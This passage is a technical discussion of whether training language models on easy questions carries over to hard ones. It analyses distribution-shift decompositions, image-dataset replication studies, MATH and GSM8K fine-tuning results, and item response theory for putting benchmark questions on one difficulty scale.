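An experiment by Cai and colleagues shows how that can happen. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person was employed, but withheld each person's level of education. The model's accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. In the decomposition, 6.3 of the 8.4 points lost fell in the middle term, which corresponds to the source term here. When the researchers added education to the West Virginia data and trained a new model, it scored 70% in Maryland. Much of the apparent difference between the states came from the missing variable. In the same way,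 if a difficulty rating ignores how long the calculations are, and B's questions need longer ones, the resulting loss of accuracy counts as an effect of the source.

The choice of $Z$ also matters in another experiment by Cai and colleagues. They compared two satellite-image classifiers on the same shift to later years and a different mix of regions, using each model's internal representation as $Z$. A conventionally trained model lost 7.4 points, with almost none of the loss in the middle term, the part that matching on $Z$ leaves unexplained. A model trained to represent old and new images alike lost 7.0 points, of which 5.3 fell in the middle term.

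An average can also hide effects that cancel. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose overall accuracy falls only from 85% at one hospital to 83% at another, while some groups of patients may fare much worse. Similarly, a change of source could lower scores by 10 points in geometry and raise them by 10 in algebra, and the source term would be zero if the two subjects had equal weight.

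### When the tiers do not overlap

If A's hardest question is easier than B's easiest, the tiers have no difficulty level in common, so the shared distribution does not exist and there is no way to estimate the source term. Cai and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. GSM8K and MATH probably overlap somewhat, because MATH includes easy prealgebra problems. GSM8K and the AIME may hardly overlap.

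Tiers that don't overlap in difficulty can still yield an upper bound on the effect of changing source. Suppose the model scores 78% on A's hardest questions and 70% on B's easiest, which are somewhat harder. If greater difficulty never raises accuracy, the change of source lowers accuracy by at most 8 points at that difficulty. It could also have no effect or even raise accuracy, since difficulty could account for the whole drop. A third set of questions that covers the missing range of difficulty could connect the tiers, but it would bring in another source.

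Even with overlap, the source term describes only the overlapping part. Cai and colleagues trained one employment model only on people aged 25 or younger and tested it on the general population. It lost 17.4 points, with −0.01 in the middle term and 17.2 in the term for people who were rare or absent in training. The near-zero middle term shows that the link between the features and employment was the same for young people in both datasets, but not whether it was the same for people over 25, because the training data had none. In the invented example, the hard tier's level 4 questions have no counterpart in A. If B's style does extra harm at that level, the decomposition counts the harm as difficulty within B, and the 16% is too low.

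### Order and units

DISDE changes the source after part of the change in difficulty and before the rest. Singh and colleagues instead use a two-term version that first changes the features and then the relation between features and outcome. For benchmark tiers, that means moving to the hard tier's difficulties within A and then switching to B. This order requires A to have questions at every difficulty level found in B, which it doesn't in the example.

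The order can matter even if the change of source has a constant effect on the odds of a correct answer. Suppose the switch from A to B always divides those odds by 1.52, which lowers a 78% chance to 70%. For simplicity, assume that all the questions in a group are equally likely to be solved.

| Where the source changes | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Source effect in points | Share of the 51-point gap |
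|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the easy tier's difficulty | 92% | 88.3% | 3.7 | 7% |
| At medium difficulty | 78% | 70% | 8.0 | 16% |
| At the hard tier's difficulty | 51.4% | 41% | 10.4 | 20% |

One remedy is to average over the orders, taking the mean of the effects at the easy and hard ends, which gives 7 points, or 14% of the gap. This is a simple case of the Shapley value from game theory, which gives each factor its average contribution over all orders. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses Shapley values to divide a term among individual variables. It compares such decompositions to the Oaxaca–Blinder method of 1973, which economists use to divide income gaps between groups into a part due to different characteristics and a part due to different outcomes for the same characteristics. Averaging makes the result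 symmetric, but it requires accuracies for easy questions from B and hard questions from A, which may not exist.

The shares also depend on the units. Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. In log-odds, the drops in the example are 1.18 within A, 0.42 for the source and 1.21 within B. The source's share hardly changes, at 15%, but the share due to difficulty within A rises from 27% to 42%.

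For a strong model, the share of the gap due to source can depend heavily on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or log-odds. Suppose a model scores 99% on easy questions from A, 98% on medium questions from A, 94% on equally difficult questions from B and 50% on hard questions from B. The change of source accounts for 4 of the 49 points lost, or 8%, but for 25% of the drop in log-odds. Both figures are correct. Points count the additional wrong answers, while log-odds give more weight to the tripling of the error rate from 2% to 6%. Readers can compute both shares if a study publishes all four accuracies.

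### Correcting for subject proportions

Matching questions on difficulty alone leaves subject shift in the source term. If each question has a subject label, part of this shift is easy to remove. MMLU's high-school and college tiers, which Hase and colleagues use, cover the same five subjects in different proportions. The counts below combine test and validation questions and match the totals Hase and colleagues report, 1,143 for high school and 603 for college.

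| Subject | High-school questions | Share | College questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 342 | 29.9% | 160 | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | 299 | 26.2% | 111 | 18.4% |
| Chemistry | 225 | 19.7% | 108 | 17.9% |
| Physics | 168 | 14.7% | 113 | 18.7% |
| Computer science | 109 | 9.5% | 111 | 18.4% |

Computer science makes up about a tenth of the high-school tier and nearly a fifth of the college tier. A hypothetical model might have the same accuracy in each subject at both levels: 80% in biology, 65% in chemistry, 60% in mathematics, 50% in physics and 40% in computer science. It would score 63.6% on the high-school tier and 60.6% on the college tier, and the gap of about 3 points would come entirely from the subject mix.

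The correction is to compute accuracy separately for each subject and then average the five results with equal weights:

$$A_{\text{tier}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} a_{k,\text{tier}}$$

where $a_{k,\text{tier}}$ is the accuracy in subject $k$. The imaginary model now scores 59% on both tiers, and the gap disappears. Any other set of weights would also remove the effect of the proportions, as long as it is the same for both tiers. Equal weights cost little precision here. At an accuracy of about 60%, the standard error for the high-school tier rises from 1.4 to 1.6 points, and the one for the college tier stays at about 2.

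The correction may also be small. Matching the high-school subject mix to the college mix means replacing about 13% of the questions. If a model's best and worst subjects are 30 points apart at each level, the difference in mix can account for at most about 4 points. For a model that scores 80% in biology, 60% in chemistry and computer science, 55% in physics and 45% in mathematics, the difference in mix would make the college score 0.3 points higher than the high-school score, because the college tier has a larger share of computer science and a smaller share of mathematics.

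Training examples also need the same subject mix in both tiers. Ten prompt examples drawn at random from the high-school questions would include about one on computer science, while ten from the college questions would include about two. A comparison of easy and hard training could then partly reflect the extra computer science example. Using two examples per subject in each prompt would avoid this.

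The method of Feng and colleagues measures the effect of proportions instead of removing it. They divide the features into two groups and replace the groups' distributions one at a time. With subject in one group and difficulty in the other, the decomposition has separate terms for the mix of subjects, the difficulty within each subject, and the gap that remains when subject and difficulty are equal. This last term is closer to a pure source effect, although topics within a subject can still differ.

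### "Harder or different" in image recognition

Researchers in image recognition faced the same problem when they rebuilt old test sets. CIFAR-10 is a set of small labelled photographs in ten classes. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) made a new test set, CIFAR-10.1, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. A broad range of models lost 4 to 10 points on the new set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) reported drops of 11 to 14 points on a similar reproduction of ImageNet, a larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They attributed the drops to the new images being slightly "harder", not to years of tuning models to the old test sets.

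*Harder or Different?* (Lu, Nott and colleagues, 2020) introduced a second reproduction of CIFAR-10, called CIFAR-10.2. It has 10,000 training images as well as 2,000 test images, so models can also train on the new data. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) explains that both reproductions took their images from the same collection as CIFAR-10, and attributes the shift to the annotators who filtered the images.

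*Harder or Different?* (Müller, Evans and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained on CIFAR-10 lost an average of about 15 points on CIFAR-10.2. It attributes 10 of those points to "hardness", the drop in score that remains when each model trains on data like its test set, and 5 to "difference", the transfer loss.

This decomposition needs training data from both sources but no difficulty ratings. The training sets should also be the same size. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and a model trained on only 10,000 would do worse for that reason alone. "Hardness" here also includes anything else that lowers a score despite matched training, such as wrong labels in the test set.

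"Difference" is not the same as a change of source either. Müller and colleagues applied the decomposition to models that detect fake speech. In one experiment, they cut each recording from 8 seconds to a quarter of a second, which removes information without changing the source. One detector's error rate rose by 33.4 points, of which 3.0 counted as difference. Another's rose by 25.1 points, of which 16.6 counted as difference, presumably because it was trained on long recordings and handled short ones badly. A change in difficulty can thus cause transfer loss by itself. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) uses "out-of-distribution" for problems that are simply harder than the training problems. When Müller and colleagues switched to recordings of public figures from social media and video platforms, the error rates of all four detectors rose by 30 to 78 points, and nearly all of the increase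 was difference.

A model trained only on the new data can also be the wrong reference. *WOODS* (2022), a set of benchmarks for time-series data, describes a task where a model scores 85% on its training domains and 10% on the test domain. The drop is misleading because the best predictor that relies only on patterns valid in every domain reaches 75%. A model trained on the test domain alone would also mislead, since it can use cues that work only there. *WOODS* instead uses a model trained on all the domains. For benchmark tiers, the equivalent would be to train the reference model on questions from both sources.

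#### Matching images on difficulty

In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) matched the images on difficulty, which is closer to DISDE. They trained ten copies of a network on CIFAR-10, averaged their predictions, and gave each image a confusion score based on how widely the averaged prediction spread over the ten classes during training. The mean score was 0.36 on the original test set, 0.55 on CIFAR-10.1 and 0.54 on CIFAR-10.2. They then sorted the images into 40 bins by score, measured accuracy on the original images in each bin, and reweighted the bins to match each new dataset.

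The reweighted accuracy predicted much of the drop, which therefore appeared to come from difficulty. The prediction was best for CIFAR-10.1 and worst for CINIC-10, which includes images from ImageNet and, according to Şimşek and colleagues, has the most label errors. But difficulty scores computed very early in training predicted too large a drop, and scores computed late in training predicted too small a drop. The unexplained remainder, which corresponds to the source effect, could therefore change sign with the choice of difficulty measure. Measuring difficulty with models is also partly circular.

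Models may not share a single difficulty scale. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) assembled 1,000 labelled images on which models that do better on CIFAR-10 do worse. A 20-point improvement on CIFAR-10 went with a drop of nearly 20 points on these images. Images that are easy for a weak model may therefore be hard for a strong one, so questions matched in difficulty for one model may not be matched for another.

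#### Errors in the matching

The reproduction of ImageNet shows how imprecise matching can create a gap. Its makers chose new images whose labels human annotators had accepted about as often as those of the original images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, point out that these acceptance rates came from only about ten annotators per image. The candidate pool contained many unclear images, and some got high rates by luck, so the chosen images looked as clear as the originals but were less clear on average. In a simple illustrative model by Engstrom and colleagues, ten annotators per image give a set in which 71% of the images follow the intended distribution and 29% are no better than the unfiltered pool.

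Engstrom and colleagues had 40 annotators judge each image again. The average acceptance rate was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the new images meant to match them. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points lost remained unexplained. Some of that remainder may reflect real differences in content. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) found more pictures of people posing in the new set's "dining table" class. It also suggests that the images' dates may matter, because some of the new ones are from 2012 to 2014 and all the originals are older.

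The same bias can affect matched questions from an easy and a hard tier. Easy-tier questions that appear to be of medium difficulty are, on average, a little easier than they appear, and similar-looking hard-tier questions are a little harder. The remaining difference in difficulty then counts as an effect of the source.

Suppose the tiers' average difficulties are 2 log-odds units apart, difficulty is normally distributed with the same spread in each tier, and 80% of the variance in measured difficulty within each tier reflects true difficulty. Hard-tier questions matched with easy-tier questions at the midpoint between the two averages are then actually 0.4 units harder, enough to lower an accuracy of 78% to about 70%. The 8-point source term in the invented example could therefore arise without any source effect. Measuring the matched questions' difficulty again can reveal this error,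 but the original measurements cannot, because they were used to match the questions.

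## What difficulty splits within one source show

Drawing easy and hard questions from the same source removes most of the matching problems, although the mix of subjects can still change with difficulty. Hase et al. and Sun et al. split datasets this way and found that training on easy data worked nearly as well as training on hard data, and sometimes better. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* also compared questions within datasets, but found that training helped less as the difficulty gap between training and test questions grew.

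### Four datasets split by human labels

Hase and colleagues used datasets that include human information about how hard each question is. For ARC they had grade levels, expert ratings from 1 to 3, and ratings of the thinking skill a question requires, from remembering (1) to evaluating (5). For StrategyQA and GSM8K they counted the facts or steps in a human solution. Their main model was Llama-2-70b, a base model, which is trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The table gives its SGR on the hard questions, with 95% confidence intervals.

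| Dataset and measure | Easy | Hard | SGR | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, grade level | 3–5 | 8 | 0.96 ± 0.10 | 0.86 to 1.06 |
| ARC, expert rating | 1 | 3 | 0.98 ± 0.36 | 0.62 to 1.34 |
| ARC, thinking skill | 1–2 | 4–5 | 1.00 ± 0.20 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| MMLU, school level | High school | College | 0.97 ± 0.59 | 0.38 to 1.56 |
| StrategyQA, facts to combine | 1–2 | 4–5 | 0.72 ± 0.93 | −0.21 to 1.65 |
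| GSM8K, solution steps | 2–3 | 6–11 | 0.79 ± 0.60 | 0.19 to 1.39 |

These estimates come from in-context learning with ten examples for ARC and MMLU and eight for the other two datasets. For linear probes and fine-tuning, Hase and colleagues used 160 examples. They would have preferred more, but the MMLU subjects they chose have only 603 college questions, which had to supply both the hard training and hard test sets. Fine-tuning on 160 examples again gave an SGR between 70% and 100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA, but did worse on GSM8K.

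Hase and colleagues summarise the table as showing that easy examples recover 70% to 100% of the gap, but that range covers only the point estimates. The interval for MMLU runs from little more than a third of the benefit of hard examples to one and a half times that benefit. Ten randomly chosen examples raised Llama-2-70b's score on the MMLU questions from 48.3% to 56.8%. If hard examples add a similar 8.5 points on the college questions, easy examples could be anywhere from about 5 points worse than hard ones to about 5 points better. The ARC interval is much narrower. Ten examples added about 6 points on ARC as a whole, so even the lower end of the grade-level interval would put easy examples less than one point behind hard ones.

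Hase and colleagues also call these results statistically significant, but they test only whether SGR differs from zero, meaning whether easy examples help at all. Even on that test, MMLU and StrategyQA have a p-value of 0.08. The test doesn't show whether easy examples help as much as hard ones. All six intervals include 1, so every row is compatible with no transfer loss, but only the grade-level and thinking-skill rows for ARC rule out a large loss.

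The ARC rows also provide a weak test for subject shift. Topics change with grade level, but expert ratings and thinking-skill ratings aren't inherently tied to topic. If the change of topics did much harm, SGR should be clearly lower for grade level than for the other two measures. It is only 0.02 to 0.04 lower, although the wider intervals are also consistent with a larger difference.

The MMLU row is only loosely a within-source result, because its two levels draw on different exams. A change of exam should make easy examples look worse, so it can't explain an SGR near 1. It could still have caused a real loss that the interval is too wide to rule out.

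GSM8K has the cleanest split, because its short and long problems share writers, format and topic. Yet its estimate is lower than those for ARC and MMLU. If that loss is real, it must come from difficulty or something that changes with it, such as the length of the worked solutions in the prompt. Prompts with more reasoning steps worked better on both GSM8K and StrategyQA in earlier work cited by Hase and colleagues, which makes a real loss more plausible. But there were only 333 hard test problems, so the loss could also be due to chance. Across GSM8K problems of all lengths, SGR was 0.98 ± 0.39, because easy examples did better than hard ones on the easy and medium problems.

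Hase and colleagues couldn't check whether Llama-2-70b had seen the test questions in pretraining. Memorised answers would probably push SGR towards 1, since either easy or hard examples could lead the model to produce them.

Easy data can be the better practical choice even when its SGR is below 1. In another experiment, Hase and colleagues assumed that hard questions cost twice as much to label as easy ones and compared linear probes trained at equal cost, for instance on 40 easy or 20 hard questions. More often than not, the probes trained on the larger easy set were more accurate on hard questions.

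### Easy and hard levels of MATH

Sun and colleagues trained on MATH levels 1–3 and treated levels 4–5 as hard. They fine-tuned Llemma, a family of base models for mathematics, on solutions written by GPT-4 (from PRM800K) and ChatGPT (from MetaMath). They tested on MATH500, which has 500 problems from all five levels.

| Model | Solutions | Trained on all levels | Trained on levels 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
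| Llemma-7b | PRM800K | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| Llemma-7b | MetaMath | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| Llemma-34b | PRM800K | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| Llemma-34b | MetaMath | 35.4% | 32.2% |

The 3.2-point difference in the last row may well be due to chance, since its standard error is about 3 points if the two scores are independent. Sun and colleagues, however, consider it too large to ignore. The difference shrank to 2.2 points when each model wrote 256 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer. For Llemma-7b with MetaMath, the easy-trained copy scored higher, at 42.4% against 41.6%.

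Nearly half the test problems are easy, so these scores don't measure transfer loss. For Llemma-7b, Sun and colleagues also report accuracy on the hard problems alone, and they trained a third copy of the model on only hard problems. The published percentages imply that 262 of the 500 test problems are hard, so the percentages can be converted into numbers of solved problems.

| Llemma-7b trained on | Hard problems solved, PRM800K | Hard problems solved, MetaMath |
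|---|---|---|
| All levels | 9.9% (26) | 13.7% (36) |
| Levels 1–3 | 12.2% (32) | 14.9% (39) |
| Levels 4–5 | 13.0% (34) | 15.3% (40) |

The transfer loss is 0.8 points (two problems) with PRM800K and 0.4 points (one problem) with MetaMath. Each difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so a true loss of 5 points remains possible. That would be a lot for a model that solves only 13% to 15% of the hard problems.

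Training on all levels raised overall scores only because it helped on the easy problems. With PRM800K, the copy trained on all levels solved 77 of the 238 easy test problems, and the copy trained on easy problems solved 67. Both had trained on easy problems, so the extra ten probably came from having more, and more varied, training problems. Sun and colleagues give a similar explanation.

The copy trained on easy PRM800K problems solved 28.2% of the easy problems and 12.2% of the hard ones. Both tiers come from the same source, so a change of source can't explain the 16-point gap. Training on hard problems instead would have raised the hard-tier score by only about one point. The rest of the gap must be due to difficulty or to a different mix of subjects at the higher levels.

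PRM800K gives the cleaner comparison, because MetaMath also contains GSM8K problems. The copy trained on MetaMath's easy problems therefore learned from two sources, while the hard-trained copy presumably learned from MATH alone. The GSM8K problems could help the easy-trained copy by giving it extra practice, or hurt it because they are less like the test. Sun and colleagues suspect that the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K may teach only the format, while the better solutions in MetaMath teach how to solve problems, which would explain why the overall gap is larger with MetaMath. The hard-only scores don't fit this explanation well, since the transfer loss is no larger with MetaMath.

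Llemma-7b is a weak model, and its low accuracy leaves little room for a transfer loss to appear. But Yadav and colleagues trained a stronger Qwen2.5 model on levels 1–3 alone, and it also lost only 0.8 points, although that test included easy problems.

#### Reward models trained on easy problems

Sun and colleagues mainly studied whether the ability to judge solutions carries over better than the ability to write them. They trained reward models on solutions to level 1–3 problems. These models score each step, the whole solution, or both. Llemma writes many solutions to each test problem, and each solution counts towards its final answer in proportion to its reward. With 1,024 solutions per problem, Llemma-34b reached 52.5% on MATH500, compared with 46.0% for an unweighted vote over 256 solutions. Sun and colleagues report that the weighting helped more on hard problems than on easy ones.

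They also used a reward model in reinforcement learning. It scored Llemma-7b's attempts at hard questions, so Llemma-7b could train on them without their answers. Every run started from the copy fine-tuned on easy problems. The table gives the results for the PRM800K version.

| Reinforcement learning | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| Easy questions, with answers | 42.0% | 14.1% | 27.4% |
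| Hard questions, with answers | 34.0% | 9.2% | 21.0% |
| All questions, with answers | 42.0% | 10.7% | 25.6% |
| All questions, with easy answers and the reward model | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |

The reward model gave the best overall score, but most of the improvement was on easy problems. The final model gained 17.2 points on easy problems and 2.7 points, or seven problems, on hard ones. It solved only two more hard problems than the model that practised on easy questions alone. The best reinforcement-learning result, 34.0% with MetaMath, beat the 33.0% scored by an earlier model that had supervision at every level, but here too reinforcement learning had added more on easy problems (9.7 points) than on hard ones (1.1). These results are therefore weak evidence of whether the reward model helps on hard problems in particular, and the weighted voting results are better evidence for that.

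Training on hard questions alone gave the worst score on hard problems, 4.9 points below training on easy ones. This difference is less than two standard errors. If the effect is real, it is likely because a model that solves one hard problem in eight rarely receives a reward.

#### Coding problems

On APPS, Sun and colleagues compared Code Llama models trained on all tiers with copies trained only on introductory problems. The table shows how much leaving out the harder tiers lowered the average share of test cases passed, in percentage points.

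| Model | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7b | 4.6 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Code Llama 34b | 3.7 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

The largest losses are on the tier that stayed in the training data. As with MATH, having less training data probably did more harm than having easier training data. Losses are larger on competition problems than on interview problems. Difficulty could explain this, but the tiers may also come from different websites, and the test had only 100 competition problems.

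### Ten difficulty bins

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* divides questions much more finely. The researchers ranked the questions in each of six datasets by how thousands of language models had answered them, and cut each ranking into ten equal bins, from 0 (easiest) to 9 (hardest). They then fine-tuned seven models on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. The models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, had 1 to 14 billion parameters, and were instruction-tuned, meaning they had already had further training to respond to requests.

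| Dataset | Content | Questions | Questions per bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1,170 | 117 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic | 1,319 | about 132 |
| MATH, level 5 only | Contest mathematics | 1,324 | about 132 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 756 | about 76 |
| BBH | A collection of separate reasoning tasks | 5,250 | 525 |
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic disciplines | 12,032 | about 1,203 |

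Gains were generally largest in bins close to the training bin, and in more distant bins accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. On MMLU-Pro, training Qwen2.5-14B on bin 0 helped on neighbouring bins, but performance worsened quickly from bin 5 onwards. On BBH, training on the hardest bins lowered accuracy on the easy questions.

The pattern was different in ARC and GSM8K. On ARC, accuracy hardly changed whichever bin the model trained on. On GSM8K, the Qwen2.5 models gained moderately across bins, while the Llama models showed no generalization to most bins. On two smaller datasets with fewer than 55 questions per bin, the models showed little sign of having learned the tasks.

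Questions with wrong answer keys could in principle fill the hardest bins, because good models fail them too. The researchers checked for these and found five in GSM8K's hardest bin, less than 4% of its questions.

Chance affects scores more in the small datasets. At 50% accuracy, a score on a GSM8K bin has a standard error of about 4.4 points, compared with 1.4 points for an MMLU-Pro bin. Testing a model on the same questions before and after training reduces this noise, but the researchers used a single random seed, and each dataset has 90 pairs of different training and test bins. A few of these pairs would show sizeable gains or losses by luck, so the overall pattern across the bins is more reliable than any single pair.

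### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Hase and colleagues and Sun and colleagues compare easy training with hard training on the same hard questions, while the ten-bin experiment compares each trained model with the untrained one. On ARC, if accuracy on the hardest bin stays the same whichever bin the model trained on, easy training is as good as hard training and the transfer loss is zero. This agrees with the ARC results of Hase and colleagues, although *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* counts it as almost no generalization across difficulties.

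Measuring the exact transfer loss for a bin would require a model trained on other questions of the same difficulty, which the experiment doesn't include. The researchers also leave out each model's score on its own training bin, since the model has already seen those answers. The nearest substitute for bin 9 is a model trained on bin 8. On datasets where gains cluster near the training bin, that model does better on bin 9 than one trained on bin 0. This difference is a transfer loss, so the studies do disagree about some datasets.

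#### Base and instruction-tuned models

Llama-2-70b had a lot to gain from a few examples of any difficulty, probably in part because the examples showed it how to lay out a solution. An instruction-tuned model can usually do this already, so fine-tuning adds less and can make the model worse.

In the ten-bin experiment, fine-tuning on MATH's own solutions or final answers made every model significantly worse than it was without training. The researchers therefore replaced these solutions, where they could, with correct ones written by a model from the family they were training, Qwen or Llama. The problems stayed the same, so the harm came from the training text rather than the problems' difficulty.

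The paper describes this replacement only for MATH. In other datasets, scores below the untrained model's could also reflect unhelpful training text. But text in an unfamiliar style should lower scores on both near and distant bins, so it explains the negative results better than it explains why gains fade with distance.

The tests also stopped each answer after 256 tokens (short pieces of text), which isn't much for a contest problem. A model that learned to write shorter solutions could score higher for that reason alone. If easier problems have shorter solutions, training on them would have an advantage unrelated to mathematical skill.

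#### Human and model-based difficulty

The ten-bin researchers think human difficulty labels are one reason earlier studies found more generalization. A question that pupils find easy may be hard for a model. If the easy and hard halves of a human split contain much the same range of difficulty for the model, generalizing from one half to the other involves little change in difficulty.

This probably explains some of the difference, since their difficulty ratings correlate only weakly with most human labels. But Llama-2-70b's accuracy still fell as difficulty rose on each of the main human measures Hase and colleagues used.

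Hase and colleagues also measured difficulty with four smaller models, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a question as hard if these models assigned low probabilities to the correct answer. They left out GSM8K because the small models did too badly on it to give a useful ranking. Llama-2-70b still got most of the benefit of training on hard questions when it trained on easy ones. The choice of human labels therefore can't fully explain the result, at least for in-context learning.

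#### Two levels and ten

Splitting questions into two groups by difficulty can hide fading, because questions just below the cut-off go into training and questions just above it go into the test. Sun and colleagues split their problems this way, with training ending at level 3 and testing starting at level 4. Training on level 1 and testing on level 5 would have been more informative.

It applies less to Hase and colleagues, who left out the middle in most of their splits. Their model-based measure put easy questions below the 30th percentile and hard ones above the 70th. With ten bins, that would mean training on bins 0–2 and testing on bins 7–9, five to nine bins apart. On MMLU-Pro, training on bin 0 already gave poor results at that distance, so Hase and colleagues' split should have been wide enough to show similar fading. However, a ranking based on four models is noisier than one based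 on thousands, so the real difference in difficulty was smaller than the percentile gap.

Hase and colleagues also found that easy data was only marginally worse than medium data on most of their measures. They did see a decline over a larger difficulty gap, when they trained on ARC and tested on college questions from MMLU, but that comparison also changes the source.

#### Amount of training

The studies trained their models for very different numbers of updates. When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-70b on 160 examples, they updated a small set of added weights about 12 times. The ten-bin study updated all the weights and went through each bin five times. At the reported batch size, that is about 73 updates on ARC, 82 on GSM8K and 750 on MMLU-Pro. A few updates may mostly bring out what a model already knows, whereas hundreds may fit it to the particular questions in one bin.

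The MATH results suggest that this is not the full explanation. Sun and colleagues trained on thousands of problems, updated nearly all the weights and still found a transfer loss of less than one point. However, their starting models were different, since Llemma had no instruction tuning to lose.

No experiment here varies one of these factors while holding the others fixed. A direct test would run the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model such as Qwen2.5-14B on the ten bins, and compare prompting with ten examples to full fine-tuning for each version.

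### Subject differences between bins

Another explanation involves domain shift. BBH combines many reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro covers many disciplines. Some of these tasks and disciplines are harder for models than others, so ranking all the questions together by difficulty also sorts them by task or discipline. Distant bins can therefore differ in subject.

Splitting a dataset by difficulty can largely separate its tasks. For example, a dataset might have five equally large tasks whose average difficulties are one unit apart, with difficulty within each task following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit. About 78% of the questions in the easiest bin would then come from the easiest task and about 20% from the next one. The hardest bin would draw on the two hardest tasks in the same proportions, so the two bins would have almost no tasks in common. If skills didn't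 carry over between tasks, gains would cluster near the training bin even if the model generalized perfectly from easy to hard questions within every task.

BBH is the source whose difficulty bins are most likely to contain different tasks. The paper's example from its easiest bin is a short logical expression to evaluate as true or false. Guessing gets half of such questions right, compared with a fifth of five-choice questions. The difficulty ratings do not correct for guessing, so tasks with only two possible answers tend to look easy. The bins may therefore differ in answer format as well as in task, and the drop on easy questions after training on hard ones may partly be a failure to adapt to different tasks.

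The difficulty bins in MATH probably differ by subject too, even though the ten-bin experiment used only level 5 problems. The model that Yadav and colleagues trained on GSM8K did far better on level 5 algebra than on level 5 geometry. If other models have similar strengths, algebra is overrepresented in the easy bins and geometry in the hard bins. Generalization may also differ by subject. The reward models that Sun and colleagues trained on easy MATH problems generalized best to algebra, intermediate algebra and precalculus, and worst to counting and probability.

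The evidence for MMLU-Pro is mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* plots the benchmark's questions in three groups, high school, college and "Other Disciplines", and each group is spread fairly evenly over the difficulty range. This makes an extreme split of subjects by difficulty less likely. But "Other Disciplines" combines several subjects, and one could be concentrated in the easy bins and another in the hard ones. The paper doesn't break down the bins by task or discipline, but its data has been released, so counting each subject's questions in each bin could settle how much the subjects differ.

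ARC and GSM8K serve as a rough control because each consists of one kind of task, and GSM8K in particular leaves little room for a change of subject. The paper's clearest cases of fading and harm are in MMLU-Pro and BBH, while training made almost no difference in ARC and helped the Qwen2.5 models moderately across GSM8K. This pattern would be expected if subject shift caused much of the fading, but also if the amount of training did, because bins in MMLU-Pro and BBH are four to ten times as large as those in ARC and GSM8K. The Llama models' failure to generalize on GSM8K doesn't fit either explanation well, and may have more to do with how those models respond to fine-tuning.

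Researchers could separate these possibilities by binning questions within each BBH task, with the easiest tenth of every task in bin 0, the next tenth in bin 1, and so on. Every bin would then have the same mix of tasks. They could also train on the same number of questions from each dataset, for example 117 per bin. If gains on BBH still faded with distance, difficulty would be the likely cause. If the fading mostly disappeared, the original result would largely reflect a subject shift within one dataset.

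Such a test would also be worth running on newer models, since Llama-2, Llemma and Qwen2.5 are several generations old. The strongest models today solve nearly all of GSM8K and MATH, so a repeat would need a harder source with enough questions at each difficulty level.

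## Putting questions from different sources on one difficulty scale

Even the hardest questions in GSM8K are grade-school arithmetic. The DISDE decomposition requires matching them with equally difficult questions from MATH, which takes a difficulty scale that covers both datasets. Item response theory (IRT) can produce such a scale from a table of right and wrong answers, but only if the datasets share questions or test-takers.

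### The Rasch model

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* ranked its questions with the simplest form of IRT, the Rasch model. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

A test-taker with ability 2 has a 73% chance of solving a question of difficulty 1, since $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%, as *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) points out.

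Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e$, or about 2.7. Two tiers are therefore 2.3 units apart if the odds of a correct answer are ten times higher on one than on the other. This distance is the same for every model, even one that solves nearly all the questions in both tiers and so scores almost the same on each.

Fitting the Rasch model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain which test-takers solved which questions. A question's estimated difficulty therefore depends on the ability of the test-takers who attempted it, as well as on how many solved it. If half of a group of strong models solve one question and half of a group of weak models solve another, both have 50% accuracy, but the one the strong models attempted gets the higher difficulty.

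The formula leaves out guessing, which matters when one source offers choices and the other doesn't. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of working out an answer. If it can also guess among four choices, its chance rises to 32.5%, and the question looks about 1.5 units easier. A common extension adds a minimum probability $c$ for guessing:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

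The extra parameter can also misjudge difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* tried it and found that it rated some easy questions as hard but guessable. A four-parameter version put some questions near the middle of the scale even though no model could answer them. The paper kept the plain Rasch model, which is reasonable for ranking questions within one dataset but less so for comparing a multiple-choice dataset with one that requires written answers.

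### Linking two tests

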